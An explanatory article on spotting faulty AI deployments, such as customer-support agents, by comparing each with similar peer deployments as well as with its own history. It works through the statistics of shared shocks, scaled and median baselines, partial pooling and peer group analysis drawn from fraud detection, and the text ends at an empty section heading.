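# Detecting anomalous AI deployments by comparing them with similar deployments

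## Judging a deployment by its peers instead of its own past

Peer comparison finds AI deployments that have started to go wrong. An operator or auditor compares many similar deployments with one another at the same moment, then investigates those that differ from the rest. The more familiar method compares a deployment with its own past. The two methods often give different results, and the difference helps locate the cause of a problem.

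Suppose a company's AI agent answers customers' questions and escalates the conversations it cannot settle to human staff. It normally escalates 16% of conversations, the rate in an invented example in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), but overnight the rate doubles to 32%. This is clearly abnormal compared with the agent's own past, and the company would naturally search its set-up for the cause. Now suppose that forty other companies run similar agents. If those agents still escalate about 16%, the company's set-up is the right place to look. Someone may have edited the agent's instructions, or the agent may have lost its connection to the order database. If all forty rates doubled too, the cause is almost certainly something the companies share, such as a new version of the underlying model, or a postal strike that prompts questions no agent can answer. Searching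 one company's settings would then be a waste of time. The doubling may still be harmful, since a bad model update would hurt all forty-one companies, but it calls for a different investigation, probably by different people.

Some vocabulary makes this exact. A deployment is one running installation of an AI system, such as a model on one host's servers, a diagnostic tool at one hospital or an agent at one company. A series is a measurement of one deployment repeated over time, here the daily escalation rate. The own-history baseline is the value that a monitor expects from the deployment's own past. The peer baseline is the value that it expects from what similar deployments are doing at the same time; those deployments form the peer group, and each member is a peer. Subtracting the baseline from the observed value gives the residual:

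residual = observed value − value the baseline predicts

The agent's reading of 32% has a residual of 16 percentage points against its own-history baseline of 16%. If its peers are at 31% that morning, its residual against the peer baseline is 1 point. A reading is an anomaly if its residual is larger than ordinary variation would produce, so the same reading can be an anomaly against one baseline but not against the other.

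An anomalous deployment is also not necessarily faulty. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) makes a similar point about fraud, which statistics alone can seldom establish, though they can show that a case deserves a closer look. Each closer look costs money, so it matters how many of them find a real fault. Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that correspond to real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it flags. A flag on a healthy deployment is a false alarm.

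Recall and precision can differ widely, as Bolton and Hand's own figures show. Suppose an operator collects 100,000 daily readings, 100 of them from deployments with a real fault, and uses a monitor that classifies 99% of faulty readings and 99% of healthy ones correctly. The monitor flags 99 of the 100 faulty readings, so its recall is 99%. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy readings. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags are correct, so its precision is 9%. At those rates, a year of daily readings from forty-one support agents would include about fifteen faulty ones, and the monitor would raise about 150 false alarms, or three a week.

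Shared events make this worse for a monitor that compares each agent with its own history. If every agent's escalation rate doubles one morning, forty-one own-history baselines produce forty-one alarms for one event. Peer baselines produce none, because the peers moved together. This avoids needless alarms if the cause was a postal strike, but it is dangerous if the cause was a bad update, because the monitor would miss it.

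### Reading the two baselines together

An operator who computes both baselines has four possible combinations to interpret.

| | Normal by peers | Abnormal by peers |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal by own history | Shared shock | Local fault |
| Normal by own history | Normal operation, or a slow shared fault | Long-standing local difference; also a new deployment, which has no history |

A deployment that behaves differently from both its past and its peers most likely has a local fault, but a deliberate local change looks the same. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions and halves its escalation rate will stand out as sharply as one whose agent broke, so the easiest first step is to ask the owner what changed.

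A shared shock is an event that changes many deployments at once, whether harmful or not. An affected deployment differs from its own past but still resembles its peers. The same pattern appears when a deployment that was odd for months starts to behave like its peers, even though the peers haven't changed. It is therefore worth checking whether the peers changed too before closing the case.

Comparing a deployment only with its own past misses long-standing differences from its peers. An agent that has escalated 30% of conversations since its first day, while its peers escalate 16%, has a steady record. The reason may be innocent, such as the company selling something complicated, or the installation may have been faulty from the start, in which case the fault is part of its baseline. A deployment with a steady record can also differ from its peers because they changed and it didn't, as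 when it misses an update that all the others received. A new deployment that differs from its peers is grouped with these cases by default, because it has no past to compare with.

When both comparisons come out normal, the deployment is usually healthy. The exception is a slow fault that most or all of the group share. If all forty-one agents become slightly less accurate each week, a baseline that the operator refreshes weekly declines with them, and no agent stands out. Detecting such a fault requires a standard from outside the group.

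### Why a deployment's own past is often a weak guide

A machine's own history is a good baseline if the machine runs unchanged for years, and comparing it with its peers adds little. Few AI deployments stay unchanged for that long.

Many deployments have no usable record of their past behaviour, either because they are new or because no record was kept. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current frameworks for deploying agents do not maintain baselines of behaviour from one session to the next. The simplest peer baseline needs only today's readings from the other deployments, so it works from a deployment's first day.

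When a deployment has a past, that past often describes a different system. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes in unusual detail the changes made to a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between 26 March and 31 August 2026, its engineers made 27 dated groups of code changes and released new behaviour to the live system three times. The April release included a new voice model, a rewritten speech-generation component and a large rewrite of the prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model. The firm called its models by fixed version names, but the vendor can change the model it serves under a fixed name.

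Accounts of other deployed agents suggest that this pace is not unique to one firm. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes an analytics agent with 574 past runs on a single benchmark, because its developers kept re-testing it as it changed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that about 12% of the deployed agents in its survey had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Interviews suggested that such long prompts tend to build up over time as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies.

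The people an agent interacts with also change. At micro1, software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. A shift in the escalation or failure rate over those months could come from the agent or from the applicants, and the agent's past rates alone are not enough to tell which.

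Changes in how a deployment is scored can also distort comparisons with its own past. Human reviewers scored samples of micro1's interviews, and a second reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. As a result, the raw average rose only 0.002 standard deviations a month from March to August. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewer, the rise was 0.102 a month. If the same two reviewers had scored several agents in the same proportions, the stricter one would have lowered all the agents' scores together, and comparing the agents would have cancelled the effect.

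Zhang and Esposito also estimate how fast evidence about a deployment goes stale. They treat the agent's reliability as a quantity that wanders at random. Just after an evaluation, the uncertainty about it (as a variance) is P₀, and each week that passes adds q. After s weeks the variance of a forecast is P₀ + qs. If D is the size of change that the firm cares about, the old evaluation stops being useful when that variance reaches D², which happens at

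s = (D² − P₀) / q

Taking D to be the largest change observed around a release gives about five weeks. The estimate is imprecise because a handful of sudden steps drive it, and it concerns evaluation scores, not alarm thresholds. But if a similar figure holds for escalation rates, a deployment's own history provides little evidence of what an ordinary Monday looks like, since five weeks of data contain only five Mondays.

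Comparing a deployment with its peers solves only some of these problems. It filters out changes that the whole group shares. When a vendor silently updates a model, the update reaches every customer who uses that model, so the peer baseline moves too and the residual stays small. But it still flags changes specific to one deployment, even improvements. Micro1's prompt rewrite would have reached no other company, so a peer comparison would have flagged it.

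Zhang and Esposito use the same logic on a smaller scale. They wanted to know whether complaints about interviews were falling, but the number of complaints also depends on traffic and on how staff sort the tickets. So they compared interview tickets, about 46 a day, with technical tickets, about 312 a day, which the same users file through the same system. Relative to the technical tickets, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month. The comparison is with a second series from the same firm rather than a second deployment, but like a peer deployment, it helps control for factors that affect both. They draw a conclusion only about the direction of the change, because applicants' readiness to complain may have shifted too.

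### The state of monitoring practice

There is little established guidance on any of this. The most direct survey of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. The report describes best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage, and lists the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools as a gap that affects every kind of monitoring.

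Several of the more specific complaints relate directly to baselines. Participants asked how to establish a performance baseline and wanted deviation thresholds that would trigger a review. They found it hard to detect drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour, and hard to keep up with how quickly vendors release new versions. One said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly. These are opinions from a workshop, not measurements of practice, but they come from people who build, host and evaluate AI systems.

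Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a later and more systematic review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, which covers 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate the monitor on a live system. For generative AI, the evidence consists mostly of vendors' claims. They list nine families of detection technique, including statistical tests against a reference sample, fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models acting as judges, but not comparison with other deployments. Such comparison could still help with two of the open problems they name: telling real drift from seasonal variation and noise, and merging the many alerts that a single failure sets off.

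One obstacle is access to data. A company can read its own agent's logs but rarely those of other companies' agents, and Rao and colleagues report that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that incentives to share it are weak. Vendors, hosts and auditors are better placed to make the comparison if they pool what they collect. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* argues that when separate monitoring systems each build a baseline for one agent, every agent can look normal by its own baseline while a pattern across the fleet goes unnoticed. The argument is plausible but rests on constructed scenarios rather than measured cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, from November 2026, reports that a workshop with more than 400 participants again found limits in monitoring, and that NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging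 can help detect AI incidents.

Rao and colleagues also cite a suggestion by Kemell and colleagues that useful methods may already exist in "relevant research that is simply framed differently." Peer comparison fits that description, because other fields developed it long before there were AI deployments to monitor. In a 2002 review of work on bank accounts, mobile phones and computer intrusion, Bolton and Hand note that a system's expected behaviour can come from its own past or from other similar systems. They mention peer group analysis, which uses similar systems, as a way to find money laundering. In *Scalable Anomaly Detection in Large Homogenous Populations*, Ohlsson, Chen and colleagues (2013) describe the general problem of finding a small number k of N systems that behave differently from the majority, when nobody knows beforehand which ones they are or what normal behaviour is.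 For example, an airline might want to pick the three most suspect aircraft out of 200 for inspection. Testing every possible trio would mean about 1.3 million hypotheses, so they recast the search as an optimisation problem that estimates normal behaviour and identifies the deviating aircraft in one step, without fault-free training data. The method assumes that healthy aircraft respond alike and that k is much smaller than N.

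## The arithmetic of the comparison

The aircraft method of Ohlsson and colleagues relies on healthy aircraft responding alike, but AI deployments often respond differently. A postal strike, for example, may bring a parcel company's support agent many more questions without affecting a bank's agent. A simple model shows how much peer comparison helps when deployments respond alike, and how much their responses can differ before the operator does better to ignore the peers.

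### A model of one reading

Let y(i,t) be the reading of deployment i on day t, such as its escalation rate. The model splits it into four parts:

y(i,t) = a(i) + b(i)f(t) + e(i,t) + d(i,t)

The usual level, a(i), is the deployment's long-run average. The shared shock, f(t), has the same value for every deployment on a given day and averages zero over time. The shock response, b(i), is how strongly the deployment reacts to that shock. A deployment with b = 2 moves twice as far as one with b = 1, and a deployment with b = 0 doesn't react. Private noise, e(i,t), is ordinary variation that affects only this deployment, such as a chance run of difficult customers. The last term, d(i,t), is the anomaly the operator wants to find, and it is zero on a healthy day.

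Econometricians use the same structure for panel data, which are repeated measurements of many units. *Linear Regression for Panel With Unknown Number of Factors* (2026) calls the product b(i)f(t) an interactive effect, because each unit has its own sensitivity to common shocks. The more familiar additive model is a special case in which a shock moves every unit equally. A fault that affects the whole group at once is part of f(t), not d(i,t).

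The monitor has to subtract each agent's usual rate before comparing it with its peers. Otherwise, it will flag an agent every morning if that agent's rate is always high. It can also miss a serious change, which is easier to overlook. If an agent's escalation rate jumps from its usual 6% to 16%, and its peers' usual rate is 16%, the raw rates match and the agent looks healthy.

To correct for this, an operator can subtract each deployment's usual level from its readings, do the same for every peer, and compare the remaining changes. Economists call this double subtraction difference-in-differences. It also hides any fault present from the first day, so the operator should occasionally compare the usual levels too.

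### How much variation each baseline leaves

An anomaly is easier to see when the residuals on healthy days are smaller, so we can rank the two baselines by the variance of those residuals. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Let σf² be the variance of the shared shock and σe² the variance of the private noise.

The own-history baseline is a(i). Subtracting it on a healthy day leaves b(i)f(t) + e(i,t). Variances of independent terms add, and multiplying a term by b multiplies its variance by b², so

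own-history variance = b(i)²σf² + σe²

For the peer baseline, the operator averages the movements of n peers. If b̄ is their mean shock response, this average equals b̄f(t) plus ē(t), the average of their n private noises. Subtracting it from the deployment's own movement leaves

(b(i) − b̄)f(t) + e(i,t) − ē(t)

Averaging n independent noises divides their variance by n, which gives

peer variance = (b(i) − b̄)²σf² + σe²(1 + 1/n)

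The shock cancels to the extent that the deployment responds to it as its peers do. The comparison also adds a little of the peers' noise to the residual, and the 1/n term represents this added noise.

This derivation assumes that private noise is independent between deployments and equally large in all of them, and that the usual levels are known. Independence is the most important of these assumptions. Suppose nine peers all run on one host, and brief disruptions on that host give their noises a pairwise correlation of 0.5 but don't affect the deployment under test. The variance of their average is then 0.56σe² instead of 0.11σe², so averaging the nine reduces noise less than averaging two independent peers would.

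The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful when deployments differ in size. If the true escalation rate is 16%, the standard deviation due to chance alone is 3.7 percentage points for a daily rate based on 100 conversations and 0.37 for one based on 10,000. Ohlsson and colleagues also assume equal variance, and note that if noise levels differ, one would need to estimate them and weight the data accordingly.

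Unknown levels matter less. If the operator estimates them by averaging the previous T days, and the days are independent, both variances grow by the same factor, 1 + 1/T, so the ranking of the two baselines stays the same. With only five Mondays to average, for example, both standard deviations rise by about 10%.

### A worked example

Suppose a deployment has nine peers. The standard deviation is σe = 1 for private noise and σf = 2 for shared shocks, and every deployment has b = 1. The units could be percentage points of escalation rate.

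Comparing the deployment with its own history gives a residual with variance 1² × 4 + 1 = 5 and standard deviation 2.24. Comparing it with its peers cancels the shock completely, leaving a variance of 1 + 1/9 = 1.11 and a standard deviation of 1.05. A fault that raises the reading by 4 is therefore a rise of 1.8 standard deviations in the first comparison and 3.8 in the second. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a healthy deployment rises at least 1.8 standard deviations above its baseline about one day in 27, and at least 3.8 on fewer than one day in 10,000.

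Now suppose that this deployment doesn't respond to the shared shock, so b(i) = 0 while its peers still have b = 1. Its own-history residual is just private noise, with a standard deviation of 1, so the fault of 4 is 4 standard deviations. The peer residual has variance (0 − 1)² × 4 + 1.11 = 5.11 and a standard deviation of 2.26, so the same fault is only 1.8 standard deviations. The peer comparison adds the shock it was supposed to remove. On a day when the shock pushes the peers up by 4, this deployment looks 4 too low if it is healthy, and normal if a fault has raised it by 4.

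### The half-response condition

Between these two cases lies a break-even point. The peer baseline leaves less variance than own history when

b(i)²σf² + σe² > (b(i) − b̄)²σf² + σe²(1 + 1/n)

Expanding the square and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

b̄(2b(i) − b̄)σf² > σe²/n

With many peers, the right-hand side is close to zero. If b̄ is positive, the condition becomes b(i) > b̄/2, so the comparison helps only if the deployment responds more than half as strongly as the average peer. For example, if a shock moves the peers by 4 and the deployment by 2, the deployment's residual is +2 against its own history and −2 against its peers. The two residuals are equally large, so the comparison doesn't help.

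Having fewer peers raises the threshold only a little, from 0.51 with nine peers to 0.63 with one in the worked example. Small shocks can also make the comparison pointless. When all deployments respond equally, the condition reduces to σf² > σe²/n, so with nine peers the standard deviation of the shocks must be more than a third of that of the noise.

Medical statisticians face a similar condition when they decide whether to subtract a patient's measurement before treatment from the one after it. If both measurements have variance 1 and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2 − 2ρ, which is below 1 only if ρ exceeds 0.5. In the trials simulated in *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, subtraction gave less precise results than ignoring the earlier measurement when the correlation was low, and more precise results when it was above about 0.5.

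### Scaling the peers' movement

Passing the half-response test doesn't make the peer baseline good. A deployment with b(i) = 2 passes easily, yet half of each shock remains in its residual. A better baseline multiplies the peers' average movement by a coefficient c suited to the deployment. Call the deployment's movement X and the peers' average movement Y. The residual X − cY has variance

Var(X) − 2c Cov(X,Y) + c²Var(Y)

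Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = Cov(X,Y)/Var(Y). *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* (2023) works through this derivation for a quite different purpose, reducing noise in the training of neural networks. In the notation used here the best coefficient is

c = b(i)b̄σf² / (b̄²σf² + σe²/n)

Comparing a deployment with its own history corresponds to c = 0, and plain subtraction corresponds to c = 1. The table shows how many standard deviations a fault of 4 represents for deployments with different shock responses and the same nine peers.

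| Shock response b(i) | Own history | Plain peer mean | Scaled peer mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Finance researchers have used all three baselines for decades to measure how an event, such as an earnings announcement, affects a company's share price. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes a constant-mean model (own history), a market-adjusted model that subtracts the market's return, and a market model that estimates a(i) and b(i) for each share. The estimates typically come from a window before the event, so that the event doesn't affect the baseline. MacKinlay recommends the market-adjusted model only where necessary, such as for newly listed companies, which have no earlier prices to estimate from.

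How much the market model helps depends on R², the fraction of a series' variance that the shared movement explains. The worked example uses a generous R² of 0.8. *Using Daily Stock Returns* (Brown and Warner, 1985) reports an average of only 0.10 for individual stocks. The standard deviation of the residual there was 0.0267 using each stock's own history, 0.0258 after subtracting the market return, and 0.0253 with the market model, only 5% lower than with own history.

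They then drew 250 samples of 50 shares, gave each share a random event date, added 1% to its return on that date and ran a test on each sample's average return. The test detected the addition in 75.6% of samples when it compared each share with its own history, and in 80.4% when it used the market model. But when all 50 shares in a sample had the same event date, the detection rates were 39.6% with own history and 84.4% with the market model.

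The gap in the second test is large because averaging 50 shares nearly eliminates the noise specific to each share but leaves the day's market movement intact. A market movement that explains a tenth of one share's variance therefore explains most of the variance of the average. An operator who asks whether 50 deployments changed after receiving the same update on Tuesday is in a similar position, and needs a comparison group that didn't receive the update. An operator checking a single deployment may gain very little from comparing it with peers if R² is as low as it was for these shares.

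Estimating the coefficient also introduces error. Senn, König and Posch (2026) show in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* that, in large samples, adjusting with an estimated coefficient never leaves more variance than plain subtraction or no adjustment. In small samples, the extra estimate carries a penalty. Part of it comes from losing a degree of freedom, which raises the variance of the test statistic by only 0.7% with 20 patients.

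A larger risk for a monitor is that past data may contain too few shocks to estimate b(i) well. Suppose an operator estimates b(i) from 30 quiet days on which the shared shock had a standard deviation of only 0.2, with private noise still at 1. Even if the peers measured the shock perfectly, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.9. When a shock of 4 then arrives, that error alone typically shifts the baseline by about 3.7, nearly as much as the fault in the example. Plain subtraction would have been safer for a deployment that resembles its peers.

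### Mean, median and weighted baselines

The mean is the most precise summary of the peers when their noise is normal and equally large, but a single broken peer can distort it. If one of nine peers has a fault that raises its reading by 18, the mean rises by 2. Every healthy deployment compared with that mean then looks 2 too low, and a deployment with a fault that raises its reading by 4 looks only 2 too high.

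The median, the middle reading, would rise by only about 0.15. This protection reduces sensitivity only slightly. With normal noise and many peers, the median's variance is about 1.57 times the mean's, but the peers' noise is a small part of the residual. In the worked example, using the median instead of the mean reduces the fault of 4 from 3.8 standard deviations to 3.7. The median is the sensible default for a group of this size.

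*Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (Brealy, Bull and colleagues, 2025) used a median across a real wind farm for a similar reason. Each turbine records the direction it faces, and the readings differed, so the researchers took their median at each moment as the wind direction for the whole farm. The right summary depends on how individual readings go wrong, and for wind speed the researchers instead used the highest reading on the farm to represent the undisturbed wind.

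When peers differ in size, weighting each one by the inverse of its noise variance gives the most precise average, but it can make the baseline depend mostly on one peer. Suppose one peer handles 10,000 conversations a day and eight others handle 100 each. If counting noise is the only noise, the large peer receives 93% of the weight. A fault in that peer would make all the other deployments look abnormal, so an operator who uses these weights should cap them.

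The weights can also come from a regression that predicts one deployment's readings from those of its peers. Astronomers used this approach on data from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which looked for the slight dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the brightness records of stars light years apart shared noise. The stars couldn't have influenced one another, so the noise had to come from the telescope. The method, called half-sibling regression in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes* (2015), predicts each star's record from the others and subtracts the prediction. Combined with a model of how planets dim a star, it led to 36 candidate planets, of which astronomers later confirmed 21.

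The method works if the telescope's effect on one star's readings can be predicted from the other stars' readings. Kepler observed about 150,000 stars for four years, whereas forty companies with five weeks of daily readings provide much less data. A regression with forty free weights can fit thirty-five days exactly, including the noise, and still predict the next day badly. Synthetic control, a method from economics, restricts the weights by requiring them to be non-negative and add up to one.

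A single shared shock may also be too simple. Support agents might respond to public holidays in one pattern and to model updates in another, in which case the model needs a sum of several b(i)f(t) terms. Crépey, Lehdili and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection on Financial Time Series*, handle this with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of series. They rebuild each series from those patterns and examine what is left over. On test data, scoring each series by the overall size of the leftover missed 64% of the series that contained an anomaly and flagged 19% of the clean ones. A neural network that scored the same leftovers missed 14% and flagged 13%, but it needed labelled examples of anomalies, which few operators of AI systems have. Adding more patterns doesn't always help. MacKinlay reports that for share prices,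 factors beyond the overall market usually add little.

### Deployments with little history

All of these baselines except the raw peer comparison need a usual level, which a new deployment doesn't have. Using the peers' average ignores real differences between companies, while the deployment's own average is based on only a handful of readings. Partial pooling combines the two averages, with weights that depend on how much data the deployment has.

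Suppose a deployment has T days of readings, from each of which the operator has subtracted the peers' movement that day. Let σ² be the variance of these adjusted readings from day to day and σa² the variance of usual levels across the peer group. The estimate of the deployment's usual level is then

w × (own average) + (1 − w) × (peers' average level), where w = T / (T + σ²/σa²)

With no data from the deployment, w is zero and the estimate equals the peers' average. As days of data accumulate, w approaches one. It rises faster if the deployment's readings are steady, or if the peers differ widely from one another, because their average then predicts any one of them poorly.

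For example, suppose a small company's new agent handles about 20 conversations a day, so its daily escalation rate has a standard deviation of about 8 points. The peers' levels average 16%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so σ²/σa² is 4. If the agent's first two days average 30%, w is one third and the estimated level is 20.7%. If it still averages 30% after 36 days, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 28.6%.

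Measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in Minnesota homes are a standard teaching example of the same effect. In course notes from the University of Toronto, Lac Qui Parle County has only two measurements, 2.42 and 2.77 on a logarithmic scale. Their mean is 2.60, while the average across all homes is 1.20. In another set of University of Toronto notes, partial pooling gives an estimate of 1.53 for the county, much closer to the overall average than to either reading.

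Partial pooling is already used for similar problems. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a health app that predicts how each user will respond to a notification. Predictions for a new user start from the pattern of the whole population and rely more on the user's own data as it arrives. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses partial pooling in AI evaluation to make estimates of a model's accuracy more stable on tasks with few questions.

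There is less evidence on finding faults. Smith, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in Offshore Wind Turbine Structures using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, simulated five turbines, four with ten observations each and a new one with two. They used partial pooling to estimate how stiff the soil under each turbine was, and from that how fast the tower should vibrate. When they simulated the sea washing soil away from a foundation, losses of 30 and 40 centimetres produced vibrations well outside the expected range. But they ran that test on a turbine with ten observations, not on the new one, and left out the effects of wind and waves. Using real data, Brealy and colleagues found that their pooled model predicted power output better than the benchmark models, including for turbines absent from its training data. They had filtered out shutdowns and other abnormal periods,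 though, so they tested the quality of the baseline but not whether it could be used to detect faults.

The same weighting works for the shock response. The response assumed for a new deployment starts at the peers' average, which amounts to plain subtraction, and moves towards the deployment's own estimate as evidence accumulates. If responses vary across the group with a standard deviation of 0.3, the deployment's own estimate would get only about 10% of the weight after the 30 quiet days described above. Partial pooling would therefore avoid most of the error that the quiet month would otherwise cause.

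Partial pooling can't help if the peers are a poor guide. *TARD* (2025), which presents a fault-detection method for fleets with changing operating conditions, notes that most approaches that apply data from established machines to new ones assume the machines behave alike. Partial pooling also makes a fault present since installation harder to see over time. If the small company's agent has a 30% escalation rate because someone set it up wrongly, the expected rate is 16% on the first morning, a gap of 14 points. After 36 days the expected rate has risen to 28.6% and the gap is only 1.4 points, so the operator's best chance of noticing is in the first few weeks.

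## Choosing the peers: nearest neighbours, clusters and fixed categories

An operator has to choose the peer group used in the calculations above, either by the deployments' past behaviour or by a label such as sector or model version. Fraud researchers developed the first approach in detail for bank accounts.

### Peer group analysis

Bolton and Hand proposed peer group analysis in 2001. For each account, a bank finds the other accounts that behaved most like it in the past, then checks whether their behaviour is still similar. An account that no longer behaves like its peers deserves a closer look. The bank needs no examples of past fraud to do this. Hand (2007), in *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud*, gives Christmas as an example of a shock that raises a customer's spending and the peers' spending together.

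Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, turned the idea into a daily procedure for card transactions. Customers use their cards at irregular times, so at any one moment there is little to compare. The researchers therefore summarised every account over the same block of days with three numbers: the mean amount spent, the number of transactions and the entropy of the merchant types. Entropy measures how evenly the transactions are spread over categories, here 16 groups of merchants plus cash machines. If p(j) is the share of transactions in category j, then

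entropy = −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j)

An account used only in supermarkets has an entropy of 0. One split equally between supermarkets and petrol stations has an entropy of 1, and one spread evenly over all 17 categories has an entropy of about 4.1. An operator could summarise an AI agent's conversations in the same way, by their number, average length and topic entropy.

To find an account's neighbours, the researchers divided three months of history into eight windows and described each window with three numbers, making each account a point in 24-dimensional space. An account's peers are the k accounts nearest to it. Before measuring distances, the researchers "whitened" each window by transforming the three features so that each had the same variance across all accounts and no two were correlated. Without this step, a feature measured in pounds could outweigh one measured in bits, and two correlated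 features would count the same difference twice.

Comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation at a bank's scale. One bank in Hand's slides had 16.8 million accounts, or about 141 trillion pairs. Weston and colleagues first sorted the accounts by number of transactions, reasoning that a rarely used account is unlikely to track a busy one.

The monitoring itself happens once a day, at midnight. For each account, the procedure summarises the past few days in the same three numbers, written as a vector y. It does the same for the peers and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

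distance = √[(y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)]

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between an agent and its peers' mean. With several features, it also accounts for which combinations of values are normal. Suppose escalation rate and conversation length have a correlation of 0.8 among an agent's peers, because long conversations often end in escalation. An agent 1.5 standard deviations above its peers' mean on both features has a distance of 1.6. An agent 1.5 above on escalation rate and 1.5 below on length has a distance of 4.7, because few of its peers escalate short conversations.

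Peers chosen for similar past behaviour already have similar levels, so the procedure compares their readings directly, without first subtracting each account's usual level. It scores only accounts with a transaction that day, so it never flags an unusually long silence. An operator who copied this rule for AI agents would need a separate check for agents that had stopped answering.

Some peers may be victims of fraud. Their behaviour can inflate the covariance matrix so that a deviating account looks ordinary (masking), or shift the mean so that an honest account looks deviant (swamping). To limit this, Weston and colleagues first score every account against its own peers, then keep only the 75% of each peer group's members that lie closest to their own peer groups that day. This discards a quarter of the peers even when none has been defrauded. The remaining peers also tend to look more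 alike than the full group does, so a distance of 4 after trimming is weaker evidence than a distance of 4 before it.

They also measure how well a group tracks its target. On each day t, they take the average squared distance between the account and its k peers,

q(t) = (1/k) Σ (y(t) − x(i,t))ᵀ (y(t) − x(i,t))

where x(i,t) is the summary of peer i, and then average q(t) over a period to get Q. A smaller Q means closer tracking. The measure matters because, as Weston and colleagues warn, the method will not necessarily work on every account. A bank can use Q to decide which accounts to monitor in this way and which to leave to other methods.

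### What the experiments found

Hand reports that the main experiment used 4,159 accounts, each with at least 80 transactions over four months and no fraud in the first three. Of these, 241 had fraud in the fourth month. The researchers chose peers using the first three months, then scored each account daily through the fourth against 100 active peers. They tried summary windows of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 14 days, with seven days as the standard setting. A longer window reduces chance variation but dilutes a sudden fault. If an agent's escalation rate doubles from 16% to 32% for a single day, its seven-day average rises only to 18.3%.

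A bank can investigate only so many accounts, so the researchers plotted the share of frauds missed against the share of accounts flagged each day. To check whether the method did more than find accounts that were unusual for the whole population, they repeated the scoring with every account except the target as the peer group. They concluded that some accounts track one another closely enough to reveal fraud, and that peer groups find frauds that are not outliers in the whole population. For instance, a thief might use a pensioner's card to buy electrical goods for £60, a purchase that thousands of customers make every day but the pensioner's peers do not.

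The sample favoured the method because it contained only busy accounts with clean histories, and 5.8% of them suffered fraud within a month. Bolton and Hand give a rate of 0.04% for active accounts in general, about 145 times lower. Where fraud is that rare, a far smaller share of the flags would be correct. The researchers could also select clean histories because they knew afterwards which accounts had been free of fraud, but an operator choosing peers today doesn't know which deployments already have a fault.

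Weston, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Fault mining using peer group analysis*, later applied the method to privately run weather stations across the UK. They point out that a device can be typical of the whole population and still differ enough from its peers to deserve a flag. A hilltop station that starts to report lowland temperatures would be an example. Weather stations resemble AI deployments more than bank customers do, because the aim is to find faults rather than fraud. However, neither study tested the method on AI systems, and AI deployments may change faster than weather instruments do.

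### Neighbour lists, clusters and categories

Peer group analysis gives every account its own list of neighbours, and the lists need not be mutual. An agent with an odd pattern may have nine neighbours but appear on none of their lists. Clustering instead divides the deployments into groups and compares each member with the rest of its group. This makes review easier, since an operator with forty-one agents might inspect four clusters instead of forty-one lists. However, clustering can separate similar deployments that fall on either side of a boundary. If one cluster covers usual escalation rates from 8% to 16% and the next covers 17% to 25%, the agent at 16% is compared with the agent at 8% but not with the one at 17%.

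Fixed categories group deployments by something the operator knows in advance, such as sector, model version or, in the clinical registry Assess-AI, hospital category. Weston and colleagues mention employees with the same job description as a natural group for detecting staff fraud. A category is available on a deployment's first day, and a fault in the deployment doesn't change it. Model version is an obvious choice for AI because an update reaches every deployment on that version.

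Members of a fixed category may have little in common beyond the label. *Unsupervised Learning for Anomaly Detection in Securities Data* (Robinson and Rudolphi, 2019) describes this problem at the bank Wells Fargo, which monitored securities accounts for money laundering. When an account opened, staff assigned it to a peer group based on type of business. One group contained both a large life insurance company and a university benefit plan, whose trading volumes and investments were too different for a useful comparison.

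Robinson and Rudolphi built new groups by clustering the accounts, starting from more than 500 variables. The new groups didn't match the old ones. For example, 40% of the accounts in one of the six old groups fell into one new cluster and 20% into another. The number of transactions and the number of days with trades mattered most in the clustering. Ranking accounts by volume and splitting them into ten bands gave similar though less nuanced groups, so an operator could try volume bands first. Robinson and Rudolphi didn't test whether the new groups led investigators to more real cases.

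### Clustering six agents with k-means

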